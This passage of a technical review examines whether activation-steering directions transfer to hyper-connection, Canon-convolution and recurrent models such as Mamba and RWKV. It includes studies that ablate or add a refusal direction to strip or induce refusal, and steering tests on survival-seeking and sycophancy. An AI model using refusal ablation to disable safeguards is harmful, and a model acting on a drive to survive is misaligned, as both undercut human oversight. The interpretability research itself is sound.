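In the small mHC-lite models, the first mixers moved a substantial share of the signal between streams, but most later ones stayed close to the identity. To see whether the later exchange mattered, Alimaskina and colleagues trained new models with the mixers fixed at the identity except in every sixth layer. Perplexity on held-out text from the training source hardly changed, going from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. On C4, a different collection of web text, perplexity improved from 57.3 to 53.9 in the smaller model but worsened from 51.0 to 55.2 in the larger one.

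Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, also found mixers close to the identity in a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters. With mHC, the median of the largest entries in the mixers' rows stayed between 0.90 and 1.0. The similarity between streams developed almost exactly as it did in a model with mixers fixed at the identity.

Their explanation is that, under the mHC constraint, any mixer that does more than swap whole streams brings the streams closer to their average and so weakens the differences between them. A model that relies on those differences may therefore do better by hardly mixing at all. Liu and colleagues allowed negative entries in the mixers, while keeping the row and column sums at one and still preventing amplification. The mixers then moved well away from the identity, and the average cosine between streams fell to nearly 0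 in the early and middle layers. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 46.1 to 47.1 per cent.

Negative entries in the mixer would complicate steering. For example, the looser constraint permits a mixer with −0.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. If a researcher adds a push towards French to stream 0 only, its coefficients across the four streams are (1, 0, 0, 0). This mixer changes them to (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so stream 0 now contains a push away from French.

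In ordinary mHC, a push on one stream can also grow or shrink more than DeepSeek's peak of about 1.6 suggests. Liu and colleagues multiplied the mixers through all 28 layers and found that the columns of the product summed to between 0.11 and 3.11. At those extremes, a push would reach the end with about a ninth or about three times its original total. Liu and colleagues wrote their own version of mHC, which may explain the difference, but the column sums are still worth checking before comparing pushes on different streams.

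In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the early mixing turned out to be important. Zhao and colleagues replaced mixers in the trained model with the identity and measured perplexity on C4:

| Change to the mixers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Identity in all layers | 42.3% |
| Each mixer in layers 0–21 fixed at its average over tokens | 0.2% |

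The model therefore depends on its early mixers, but hardly on how they vary from token to token. Average mixers, recorded once, may be accurate enough to predict how a push will spread. However, perplexity averages over ordinary text, and a specific behaviour could depend more strongly on the variation.

The 41 per cent increase is compatible with the small loss in the mHC-lite experiment. Alimaskina and colleagues imposed the identity during training, so the rest of the network could adapt to it. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later blocks were trained on mixed streams, and the mixing was removed only afterwards. The replacement shows that this model depends on early mixing, but it doesn't show that a model trained without it would be worse.

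### Similar streams are not interchangeable

The four streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash start as identical copies and diverge within the first layer or so. From layer 1 onwards, the average cosine between them ranges from 0.235 to 0.564. Streams 1 and 2 are the most similar, with an average of 0.560, and streams 0 and 3 are the least similar, with an average of 0.288. The streams become more similar around layers 10 to 13, less similar around layers 27 to 29, and more similar again towards the output.

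Peng and colleagues compared the streams in their 781-million-parameter mHC model using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs that are similar in one stream are also similar in the other. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups with high CKA within each group. This division faded towards the output.

Rotating one stream leaves CKA unchanged, so two streams can have a CKA of 1 and still encode a concept such as French along perpendicular directions. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some of its models the cosine between streams fell to about 0.3 near the output, while CKA stayed close to 1 throughout. A researcher who wants to reuse a direction from one stream in another therefore cannot rely on CKA.

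Peng and colleagues also tested whether one stream can make up for another. They set two streams to zero and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-word predictions moved. Then they restored one of the two and computed the share of the damage that this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream at zero) / (KL with both at zero)

Averaged over layers, the results were:

| Stream left at zero | Restoring stream 0 | Restoring stream 1 | Restoring stream 2 | Restoring stream 3 |
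|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 84.4% | – | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 58.5% | – | 71.5% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% | – |

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 repairs much of the damage from losing both. Streams 1 and 3 are also fairly similar by CKA, but restoring stream 3 repairs 82.4 per cent of the damage from losing that pair, while restoring stream 1 repairs only 66.6 per cent. The model therefore relies more on stream 3. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model may use similar streams to different degrees.

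They interpret high recovery in both directions as redundancy, but this isn't the only explanation. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance. If two streams contribute the same vector to a block's input, losing both produces four times the divergence of losing one. Restoring either then removes 75 per cent of the divergence, even though the block was using both. If the contributions were perpendicular and equally large, recovery would be 50 per cent. Setting whole streams to zero is not a small disturbance, so these figures are only rough reference points. But they show that recoveries of 58 to 84 per cent could come from streams whose contributions add up, without either being a backup for the other. The difference between streams 1 and 3 doesn't have this problem, because both recoveries have the same denominator.

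A second experiment pointed to the same two streams, 0 and 2. Peng and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, then copied a single stream's activation at one layer from the original run into the changed run. Copying stream 0 or 2 affected the predictions more than copying stream 1 or 3, and stream 2 still had a strong effect well into the middle layers. Because the model passed a basic knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, they measured shifts in the whole set of next-word probabilities instead of changes in correct answers. The experiment therefore shows which streams influence the output, but it doesn't locate any particular fact or concept.

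Agarwal and colleagues' retrieval models help explain what makes streams differ. They expanded ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder, to two or four streams and fine-tuned it for search. One output matched queries with documents by shared words and the other by meaning. When both outputs read all the streams, the streams remained highly similar throughout the network. When each output had its own streams, the streams for different outputs separated in the last layers. In the four-stream model, the cosine similarity between streams for different outputs fell to about 0.26, while it stayed at about 0.99 between streams for the same output.

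Giving each output its own streams also improved search quality, and the improvement remained when Agarwal and colleagues retrained the models with identity mixers. The benefit must therefore have come through the read and write weights. In these encoders, the streams diverged because later parts of the model used them for different purposes. Streams can also diverge without separate outputs, as they do in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which merges all its streams to predict the next token.

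### Why the models may disagree

The models differ in so many ways that no one can yet attribute their patterns to size alone.

| Study | Model | Training | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alimaskina and colleagues | mHC-lite, 0.12 and 0.36 billion parameters | from scratch, 1.3 billion tokens for the smaller model | one dominant stream |
| Liu and colleagues | mHC, 0.75 billion parameters | from scratch, about 15 billion tokens | almost no mixing |
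| Peng and colleagues | mHC, 0.78 billion parameters | from scratch on a broad text collection | two groups of streams, used unequally |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion parameters | from scratch, over 32 trillion tokens | leading stream changes with depth |
| Agarwal and colleagues | ModernBERT with added streams | fine-tuned on 90,000 search examples | streams stay alike unless they feed different outputs |

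Training length is one plausible cause. When Alimaskina and colleagues increased the training text from 1.3 to 5.2 billion tokens, mixing between streams grew slowly but remained weak. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on over 6,000 times as much text as the longest of those runs, so the small models may show only an early stage of this growth. But training length can't be the whole explanation, because the late mixers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash are still close to the identity.

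The mixers' initial values probably matter as well. Liu and colleagues started their mixers at the identity, and the mHC mixers stayed near it. With four streams, the mixers in the retrieval models started much further from the identity, with an average diagonal entry of 0.48, and stayed near that value when all streams shared one purpose. A near-identity mixer may therefore reflect its initial values as much as any learned preference for separate streams. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because they can't tell from the finished model whether late mixing was useless or the normalisation weakened the training signal that would have produced it.

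A larger model also has more layers over which the leading stream can change, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differs from the small models in its attention and feed-forward blocks. Even its close relatives need separate measurements, because a revised design may divide work among the streams differently, as may be the case for the successor described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which uses Single-Pass mHC.

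### What to expect from a direction found in one stream

These studies measured how models use their streams but did not test refusal. The direct evidence on refusal comes from a September 2026 study of a 320-billion-parameter model with four streams, where a single difference-of-means direction still controlled much of the model's refusal. The stream measurements suggest how much the choice of stream should matter for concepts in general.

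In a model with one dominant stream, a direction from that stream should behave much like a direction from an ordinary transformer. If the read weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), adding a vector to stream 2 changes the next block's input seven times as much as adding the same vector to stream 0. The average of the four streams should be a reasonable substitute for stream 2 when finding the direction, because the longest vectors contribute most to the average.

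If the leading stream changes with depth, as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a test that steers stream 0 at every depth could make a concept look unsteerable in the second half of the network. Repeating the late-layer steering on the streams that the following blocks weight most heavily would show whether the choice of stream caused the failure.

When the streams stay nearly identical, as in the retrieval models with shared outputs, any of them should give almost the same direction. The choice of stream then mainly affects steering strength, because adding v to one stream has only part of the effect of adding it to all four.

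Streams are harder to interpret when they contribute the same information but aren't equally important. A direction for French might be readable in streams 1 and 3, but in a model like the one Peng and colleagues studied, steering along it in stream 3 would probably have more effect. Ablating the direction in only one stream could also change very little, because the blocks would still receive information about French from the others. A weak effect would then show only that the model doesn't depend on that stream alone for French, not whether it depends on the direction.

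## What local convolution does to a direction

Local convolution changes what a block receives at a given token, because a short filter adds weighted copies of the preceding tokens' vectors. In the released designs described here, a direction added to the residual stream remains unchanged in the stream itself, but the blocks also receive it at the next few tokens, usually at a different angle.

### Where the filters sit

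Let z(t) be the vector that reaches the filter at token t. With a window of four tokens, the filter computes

z′(t) = w₀ ⊙ z(t) + w₁ ⊙ z(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ z(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ z(t−3)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and anything before the start of the text counts as zero. Engineers call this a causal depthwise convolution. It is causal because no later token contributes, and depthwise because every entry, or channel, has its own four weights and never mixes with the others. The weight vectors w₀ to w₃ are the filter's taps. Unlike attention weights, they are the same for every token and every prompt, so anyone who has the model can calculate in advance what a filter will do to a given direction.

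A Canon layer also adds its input to the result, which raises the current token's weight from w₀ to 1 + w₀. Allen-Zhu found that transformers trained more slowly and less stably without this inner connection. It lies inside the block and is separate from the skip path around the block. He labels the four positions A to D:

```
ATTENTION BLOCK
  x ───────────────────── skip path ─────────────────────► (+) ──► new x
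  x ──► norm ──► [A] ──► Q, K, V ──► [B] ──► attention ──►  ↑

FEED-FORWARD BLOCK
  x ───────────────────── skip path ─────────────────────► (+) ──► new x
  x ──► norm ──► [C] ──► widen ──► [D] ──► narrow ───────►  ↑
```

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values that attention computes from its input. Mamba-type blocks have a filter in a position similar to B. That filter has no inner skip connection, and a nonlinear function usually follows it.

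| Filter | What it acts on | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Canon-A | normalised input of the attention block | d |
| Canon-B | queries, keys and values | 3d, or fewer if heads share keys and values |
| Canon-C | normalised input of the feed-forward block | d |
| Canon-D | inner values of the feed-forward block | twice the block's inner width, if gated |
| Mamba's filter | projected input, before the recurrent state | 2d |
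| Output-side filter | a block's output, before it rejoins the stream | d |

None of these filters is on the skip path. In a larger follow-up study, Allen-Zhu specifies that Canon-A and Canon-C act on the output of the normalisation step, which is inside the block. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) gives Mamba's update as the old state plus the block's output, and the convolution appears only in the formula for that output. So x(l+1) = x(l) + F still holds at every token, but F now also depends directly on the neighbouring tokens. A vector added at "bridge" stays there, in the same direction, except for what the blocks add in response.

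Output-side filters are a recent variation. According to Allen-Zhu, two open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), filter the outputs of their attention and feed-forward blocks, and also have filters at position B. The skip path is still unfiltered, but what a block produces at one token also enters the stream at the next few tokens. "The block's output" can therefore mean the vector before or after the filter. A vector added before the filter enters the stream at several tokens, while one added after it enters at a single token and keeps its direction.

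Future designs could affect the skip path itself. To reduce computation, Allen-Zhu suggests adding a filtered copy of one layer's state directly to the next layer's, though he has not tested this. A vector added to the stream would then spread to neighbouring tokens even if no block responded to it. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) proposes replacing short filters with attention over a small window. The attention weights would vary with the content, so the model's parameters alone would not determine the effect on a direction.

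### A push reaches the next tokens

Suppose a researcher adds v to the stream at token t, and v reaches a Canon layer unchanged. (The normalisation step rescales it first, as in any transformer, but we can ignore that here.) The filter's output changes at four tokens:

- at t, by (1 + w₀) ⊙ v
- at t+1, by w₁ ⊙ v
- at t+2, by w₂ ⊙ v
- at t+3, by w₃ ⊙ v

The effect on each copy depends on whether the channels have equal weights. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and some invented weights:

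| Token | Total weights | What arrives | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | (1.2, 1.2) | (0.72, 0.96) | 1.20 | 0° |
| t+1 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.30, 0.08) | 0.31 | 38° |
| t+2 | (0.1, −0.3) | (0.06, −0.24) | 0.25 | 129° |
| t+3 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0° |
| t+4 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | – |

Equal weights only rescale v, as at t and t+3. The unequal weights at t+1 shrink the second entry much more than the first and turn v by 38 degrees. At t+2, a negative weight turns the copy so far that it points partly away from v.

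Filters in sequence extend the reach, so a block with both Canon-A and Canon-B can carry the push to t+6 before attention has moved anything. Attention in an ordinary transformer can already carry a push to any later token, so leakage within an attention block is a difference of degree. But Canon-C or Canon-D lets the feed-forward block at t+1 respond to a push at t before an attention block has carried it there, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer.

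If the researcher adds v at every token, as many steering methods do, leakage matters much less. From the fourth token onwards, each token receives all four copies, which sum to (1 + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ⊙ v. With the weights in the table, this sum is (1.14, 0.88), which is longer than v and about 15 degrees away from it. So a difference in steering strength between two models could come partly from the sum of their taps, and its size could depend on whether the researcher adds the vector at one token or at all of them.

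### What the rotation does and does not matter for

In a real model, v has thousands of entries. If its size is spread over many of them, and one tap's weights have mean μ and standard deviation σ across the channels and are unrelated to v, then

cos(v, w ⊙ v) ≈ μ / √(μ² + σ²)

With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the cosine is 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. For the current token, the inner skip connection raises the mean to 1 + μ. If μ = 0 and σ = 0.3 there, the cosine is 0.96. The current token's copy therefore stays close to v, while the neighbours' copies can be almost perpendicular to it. For a particular direction and filter, one can multiply the two vectors elementwise and measure the angle between the result and v.

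Such a rotation is not damage in itself. Suppose a filter had only its first tap. The matrix M that follows would then compute

M(w₀ ⊙ v) = (M diag(w₀)) v

which is what an ordinary block with slightly different read weights would compute. Training adjusts M and the filter together, so the block can respond to v exactly as it would have done without the rotation. The normalisation step in ordinary transformers also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, and directions work there.

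Rotating the neighbours' copies may even be useful. Allen-Zhu points out that different weight vectors mark each copy with its distance from the current token. Giving all channels the same weight, such as 0.4 for the previous token and 0.2 for the one before, can make a model worse, whereas even fixed random weights for each channel improved it. In "stone bridge", the copy of "stone" at "bridge" points in a different direction from the original, so the block can use that direction to identify "stone" as the previous token. A push towards French at "stone" may therefore represent something like "the previous word is French" at "bridge".

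The rotation causes trouble when a direction is moved from one side of a filter to the other. A vector estimated after Canon-A describes the filtered space, and adding it to the residual stream sends it through the filter again. In the table's example, normalising the copy measured at t+1 gives (0.97, 0.26), which has a cosine of 0.79 with the original v. Reading and steering on the residual stream avoids this problem.

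Local convolution also affects comparisons between models. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, because one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match. With several different taps at position A or C, this generally no longer works, because each tap multiplies particular entries and one matrix M cannot compensate for all the taps at once. One can still reorder the entries or flip their signs, so two separately trained Canon models still need a transport map, but a rotation that aligns their residual streams does not generally preserve what their filters compute. Filters at position B or inside a Mamba block act after a projection, so they leave the stream's axes arbitrary.

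### Choosing the token again

Because the filter is linear, a difference of means passes through it in the same way as a single vector. If r(t) is the difference at the filter's input, the difference at a Canon layer's output is

r′(t) = (1 + w₀) ⊙ r(t) + w₁ ⊙ r(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ r(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ r(t−3)

An average taken at the last token after a filter mixes four averages, each with its own rotation. The residual stream picks up this mixture only indirectly, when a block reads filtered vectors and writes something based on them. But the effect can add up over many blocks, so the last token may no longer be the best place to read a concept.

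Chat models are probably the most affected, because the standard search for a refusal direction reads only the template tokens after the user's message. In a model with Canon layers, the first filter copies the end of that message into the first three template tokens. If the reviews in a sentiment test end with "wonderful" or "dreadful" immediately before the template, the activations at the template tokens differ between the two classes before any attention block has run.

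This could make a concept readable earlier in the template, but it could also bring in accidental features. If most of the positive reviews end with an exclamation mark and most of the negative ones with a full stop, the filter copies this difference too. The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem. A template token is identical in every prompt, so with little other variation to hide it, even a copy a tenth of the original size could separate the classes perfectly. It makes sense to end both classes of prompt with the same words, ideally more than the filters up to the chosen layer can span, and to report the length of r along with the AUROC.

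No published experiment seems to have measured this effect on template tokens, so these are predictions from the formula. A shift in the best position wouldn't confirm them on its own, because it already varied among the ordinary transformers that Arditi and colleagues studied.

### Position sweeps and tap patching

A position sweep repeats the search at each of the last several tokens. For sentiment, the researcher could write reviews of equal length that differ in one word, then compute r at that word and at each of the next eight tokens, both before and after a filter. Comparing the two profiles helps to locate the shift:

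| Largest difference before the filter | Largest difference after the filter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| at the word | at the word | the concept stays where it was |
| at the word | one token later | this filter moved it |
| one token later | one token later | an earlier layer moved it |
| spread over many tokens | spread over many tokens | attention, a recurrent state or earlier filters spread it |

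The sweep should cover several layers. Allen-Zhu found that adding Canon layers only at the first layer gave a small part of the improvement from adding them throughout the model, so later filters evidently matter too. Sweeping more layers adds many candidates, so the final test needs prompts that were not used to choose among them.

A sweep shows where the model contains information about a concept, not whether it uses the information there. Tap patching tests this by changing one tap's contribution at one token. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a single word and stores the filter's inputs z for the original and z* for the changed prompt. Then, in a new run on the original prompt, the filter's output at the next token becomes

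z′(t+1) + w₁ ⊙ (z*(t) − z(t))

Only the previous-token tap at t+1 now carries the changed word. If the model's answer moves towards the answer for the changed prompt, the model uses what this tap carries. Repeating the test for each tap and token shows which of the filter's connections affect the answer.

A normalised logit difference makes the results comparable. (A logit is the raw score the model gives to a possible next token.) Let D be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The measure is

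(D patched − D changed) / (D original − D changed)

The measure is 1 if the model behaves as it does on the original prompt and 0 if it behaves as it does on the changed one. If D is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the changed prompt and −2 after patching one tap, the measure is 2/8 = 0.25, and that tap carries most of the relevant information.

The same method works for a direction. After adding v at token t, the researcher can subtract w₁ ⊙ v from the filter's output at t+1 and see whether the steering effect changes. If it doesn't, that scaled copy of v probably didn't contribute, at least while the rest of the intervention was in place. As a control, the researcher can subtract a random vector of the same norm at the same token.

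In Mamba, a nonlinear function follows the filter, so the effects of changing each tap separately may not add up to the effect of changing them together. Information can also travel between two tokens through the recurrent state as well as the filter. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues found it difficult to cut the whole connection from one chosen token to another, and instead blocked everything that a token sent to all later tokens. Tap patching isolates the short-range route through the filter but leaves the recurrent route open.

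### A Mamba layer that moves names by one token

The best evidence that filters shift information in a trained model comes from Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. In each prompt, one sentence names three people who go somewhere, and a second says that two of them give something to the third but stops before the third person's name, which the model has to supply. For example, if Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give a necklace to someone, the answer is "Lucas". The model was right about 96 per cent of the time on their templates.

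The first step was to find which layers have to move information between tokens. This exchange was corrupted in every layer, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always restored first, and restoring it had a large effect.

A comparison of what each token added to layer 39's recurrent state with the state at other tokens showed that the contributions that persisted came one token after each name. Either an earlier layer had already moved the names, or layer 39's filter was moving them. Patching the filter's taps separately supported the second explanation, because the previous-token tap mattered at the position after the name. A later automated search for the relevant connections found the same shift.

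Knowing about the shift let them control the output. For each name, they averaged the input to the recurrent state at the token after the name, using 50 to 100 examples per name and position. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this raised the new name's logit above the original's. The change is a difference of means between two names, so a direction still controls behaviour here, but one has to take it at the token after the name instead of at the name itself.

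The averages also depended on where in the prompt a name appeared. Those from the first three names were largely interchangeable with each other, but much less so with those from the fourth and fifth, which repeat earlier names. The filter alone can't explain this. With all four taps working, it could have marked a name as following a full stop, but in this model the earliest tap is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the filter spans only three tokens. Within that span, the fifth name looks the same as the third, so some earlier layer must have already marked the repetition. It is therefore worth checking the tap weights before predicting how far a push will leak, because the filter's actual reach can be shorter than its nominal window.

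This is one behaviour in one small model, and the prompts used only single-token names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why the model shifts names. In limited tests with longer names, the persistent contribution came after the name's first token rather than its last, so a rule such as "read one token after the word" could fail on those names.

### Why a model might shift information, and when it need not

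One possible reason for the shift is that it helps with recall. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a theoretical circuit in which the filter combines each token and the one before it into a single vector. The recurrent state can store this pair, so when the first token appears again, the model can retrieve the second. The circuit shows why a model that has to link neighbouring tokens would benefit from moving information one step forward. It doesn't fully explain layer 39, because the token after a name in those prompts is usually a comma or "and", which isn't worth recalling.

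Training experiments indicate that Mamba's reliance on its short convolution depends on the task. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports that Mamba relies on the convolution for simple associative recall. On a related task where the two items can be further apart, one version of Mamba without the convolution reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, though models with it did better. Patching showed that the models without it had learned a two-layer procedure like the one transformers use. So we can't assume that a particular concept passes through a model's short convolution, and the direction for one concept may shift while the direction for another stays in place.

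Experiments on factual recall show a similar contrast between the inside of a block and the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. They ran each model on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", changed the subject to Pelé, and restored one residual state at a time from the original run. They averaged the results over 400 facts.

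In Mamba's early and middle layers, restoring the state at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. In later layers, the last token of the prompt mattered most. Earlier studies found the same two positions in transformers. The shift in layer 39 of the smaller model doesn't contradict this, since it happens after the block reads the residual stream. A position sweep on the stream could therefore look the same as in a transformer, even if a sweep inside the block shows the information one token later.

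Sharma and colleagues also tested how much of the recall is roughly linear. For each of 26 kinds of fact, they replaced the model's computation from the subject's state to the answer with one linear map plus an offset. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. This is encouraging for the transfer of linear methods, although a linear map from subjects to answers differs from a direction for one concept. Most of the study treats the filter and the recurrent state as one component, so its results there don't isolate the filter's contribution.

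### What the Canon experiments leave open

The Canon papers show that short filters improve model performance, but they don't measure how the filters affect directions. Allen-Zhu first tested the filters on artificial tasks with small models. In transformers, the filters let a model follow two to four times as many steps in a chain of links. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from variation between random seeds.

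Allen-Zhu's follow-up study used 10 to 20 times as much text, and the improvement became clear. The table gives the average score on 13 standard benchmarks, and the score on MMLU alone, for a Llama-style transformer without and with Canon layers. Each score is the better result from two learning rates.

| Parameters and training tokens | 13 benchmarks, without → with | MMLU, without → with |
|---|---|---|
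| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |

At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. Some retrieval results changed much more, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a stated birth year among 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, which rose from 39.8 to 93.1 per cent. A model that finds information so differently might also store it at different tokens, but we can't tell from accuracy scores whether it does.

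Allen-Zhu has released the 16 transformers from this comparison, which form eight matched pairs. The models in a pair share their training data, data order, random seed and learning rate, but differ in both their filters and their position encoding. The Canon models apply rotary position encoding, which gives attention the distance between two tokens, to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, whereas the ordinary models apply it to all of them. Allen-Zhu made this change because the filters partly replace position encoding in locating nearby tokens. If the best position for reading a concept differed within a pair, either difference could be responsible. He also trained 48 linear models, with and without additional Canon layers, but did not release their weights.

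As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a probing or steering test on these pairs or any other models with and without Canon layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* includes two recurrent models, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, but no Canon model. The released pairs would allow a direct test with a harmless concept such as language or sentiment. They are less suitable for testing refusal because they are base models, so both models in a pair would first need the same post-training.

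## Tests on recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers have steered models that use short filters and also replace some or all attention with recurrence, a more drastic change. These are the hardest published tests of whether directions survive a new architecture, but they are confounded because several parts of the model change at once.

### Mamba, RWKV and Zamba2

A recurrent model keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token, whereas attention looks back over all the earlier tokens. In a Mamba block, the input first passes through the short convolution, which gives u(t), and then enters the state h:

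h(t) = exp(Δ(t) A) h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) u(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t) + D u(t)

A and D stay fixed after training, while the model computes Δ, B and C at each token. The step size Δ sets how much of the old state remains. If A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of it and a step size of 2 keeps 14 per cent. B controls what enters the state, and C controls what the block reads out of it. The block then turns y into its output, which it adds to the residual stream.

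RWKV alternates time-mix blocks, which have the recurrent state, with channel-mix blocks, which function roughly like feed-forward blocks. Both blend each token with the previous one. Zamba2 is a hybrid made mostly of Mamba2 blocks, with attention at 13 of its 81 layers.

| Model | How tokens exchange information | Write sites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Mistral | attention | attention output, feed-forward output |
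| Falcon-Mamba | short convolution and recurrent state | block output |
| RWKV-6 | blending with the previous token and recurrent state | time-mix output, channel-mix output |
| Zamba2 | as in Mamba, plus attention at 13 layers | Mamba output, attention output |

In all these models, every block adds its output to a single residual stream, so tests on them can show whether directions depend on attention but give no direct evidence about multiple streams.

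These tests can't separate the effects of recurrence from those of local convolution either. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) started from a simple linear-attention model and added the components of Mamba-2 one at a time. A convolution over just two tokens improved the model significantly, while most of the other components brought only minor gains. Comparing Mamba with a transformer therefore changes two things that matter, the recurrence and the convolution. A direction that works in Mamba has survived both changes, but if a direction fails, the cause could be either change or a difference in training.

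### Contrastive steering in 2024

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applying contrastive activation addition to Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B. They compared Mamba with BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text, and RWKV with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV and BTLM on the same chat dataset. Their two-choice test questions covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a wish to survive.

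Steering worked best in the middle layers, as it does in many transformers, but its effects were moderate. It changed the probability of choosing the answer that showed a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). The effects on RWKV were generally smaller than those on Llama 2, though they varied more smoothly with steering strength. For each strength, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, so noise probably inflated some of these figures.

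Steering hardly changed refusal in Mamba, but it hardly changed it in BTLM either, so the recurrent architecture is unlikely to be the reason. The multiple-choice format may explain this better, since Epifantsev and colleagues found that such questions barely activate the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in training also weaken the comparison between RWKV and Llama 2's chat version. Llama 2's chat version had gone through extensive safety training, whereas RWKV had only been fine-tuned on general chat data and may have had little refusal behaviour to steer.

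Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues computed a difference of means on this state and added it there instead of to the activations. Combining the two interventions had less effect than the sum of each alone, probably because steering the activations already changes the state. In one example, they took the difference in state between "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to RWKV's state once, at the last token before the answer. Asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French. A single addition can keep influencing the text because the state carries over from token to token.

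They also found good evidence of readability. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the right answers from the residual stream when "Bob" appeared, even on harder questions, with an AUROC above 0.7. The results were similar for Mamba and BTLM.

### Ablation relative to an average

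Marshall and Belrose returned to RWKV later in 2024, together with Adam Scherlis. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, they replace the zero of ordinary ablation with the average for text that lacks the concept. If μ⁻ is the average activation of that text, r the difference of means and v the unit vector along r, the affine edit is

x′ = x − (v · x) v + (v · μ⁻) v + αr

The first subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term restores the coefficient to its average without the concept. The parameter α then sets the level of the concept, where 0 gives the average without it and 1 gives the average with it.

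For example, suppose v measures French and the average activations are (20, 3) for English text and (22, 3) for French, so r = (2, 0) and v = (1, 0). Take a text whose activation is (21, 4):

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add r | (23, 4) |
| Ordinary ablation | (0, 4) |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | (20, 4) |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | (22, 4) |

Ordinary ablation moves the text by 21, more than ten times the distance between English and French, to a point unlike any the model has processed. The affine edit moves it by 1 in either direction. Addition doesn't depend on where zero lies, so it avoids this particular problem.

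Something similar seems to have happened in RWKV. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose tested ten models, editing the residual stream at one middle layer and at every token. In a fine-tuned RWKV v5 model, ordinary ablation of the refusal direction produced strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit left the text fluent. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was far too strong in RWKV, though not in Llama 2. The affine edit could also induce refusal. In Llama 3 8B, setting α to 1 made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

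The RWKV comparison relies on reading the generated text, and the team also chose the layer by looking at outputs. This shows that gibberish after an ablation isn't evidence that a direction is missing, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary ablation fails in recurrent models. Comparing v · μ⁻ with ‖r‖ takes very little work and shows in advance how far ablation will move a typical activation.

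### Scaling a Mamba layer

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered Mamba in a different way, by multiplying activations in one layer of a 130-million-parameter model by 5 or by 2, depending on how much next-word accuracy fell without them. They chose the activations by how strongly each varied with the step size, which gave 668 candidates out of 768. The method raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models, most of them state-space models.

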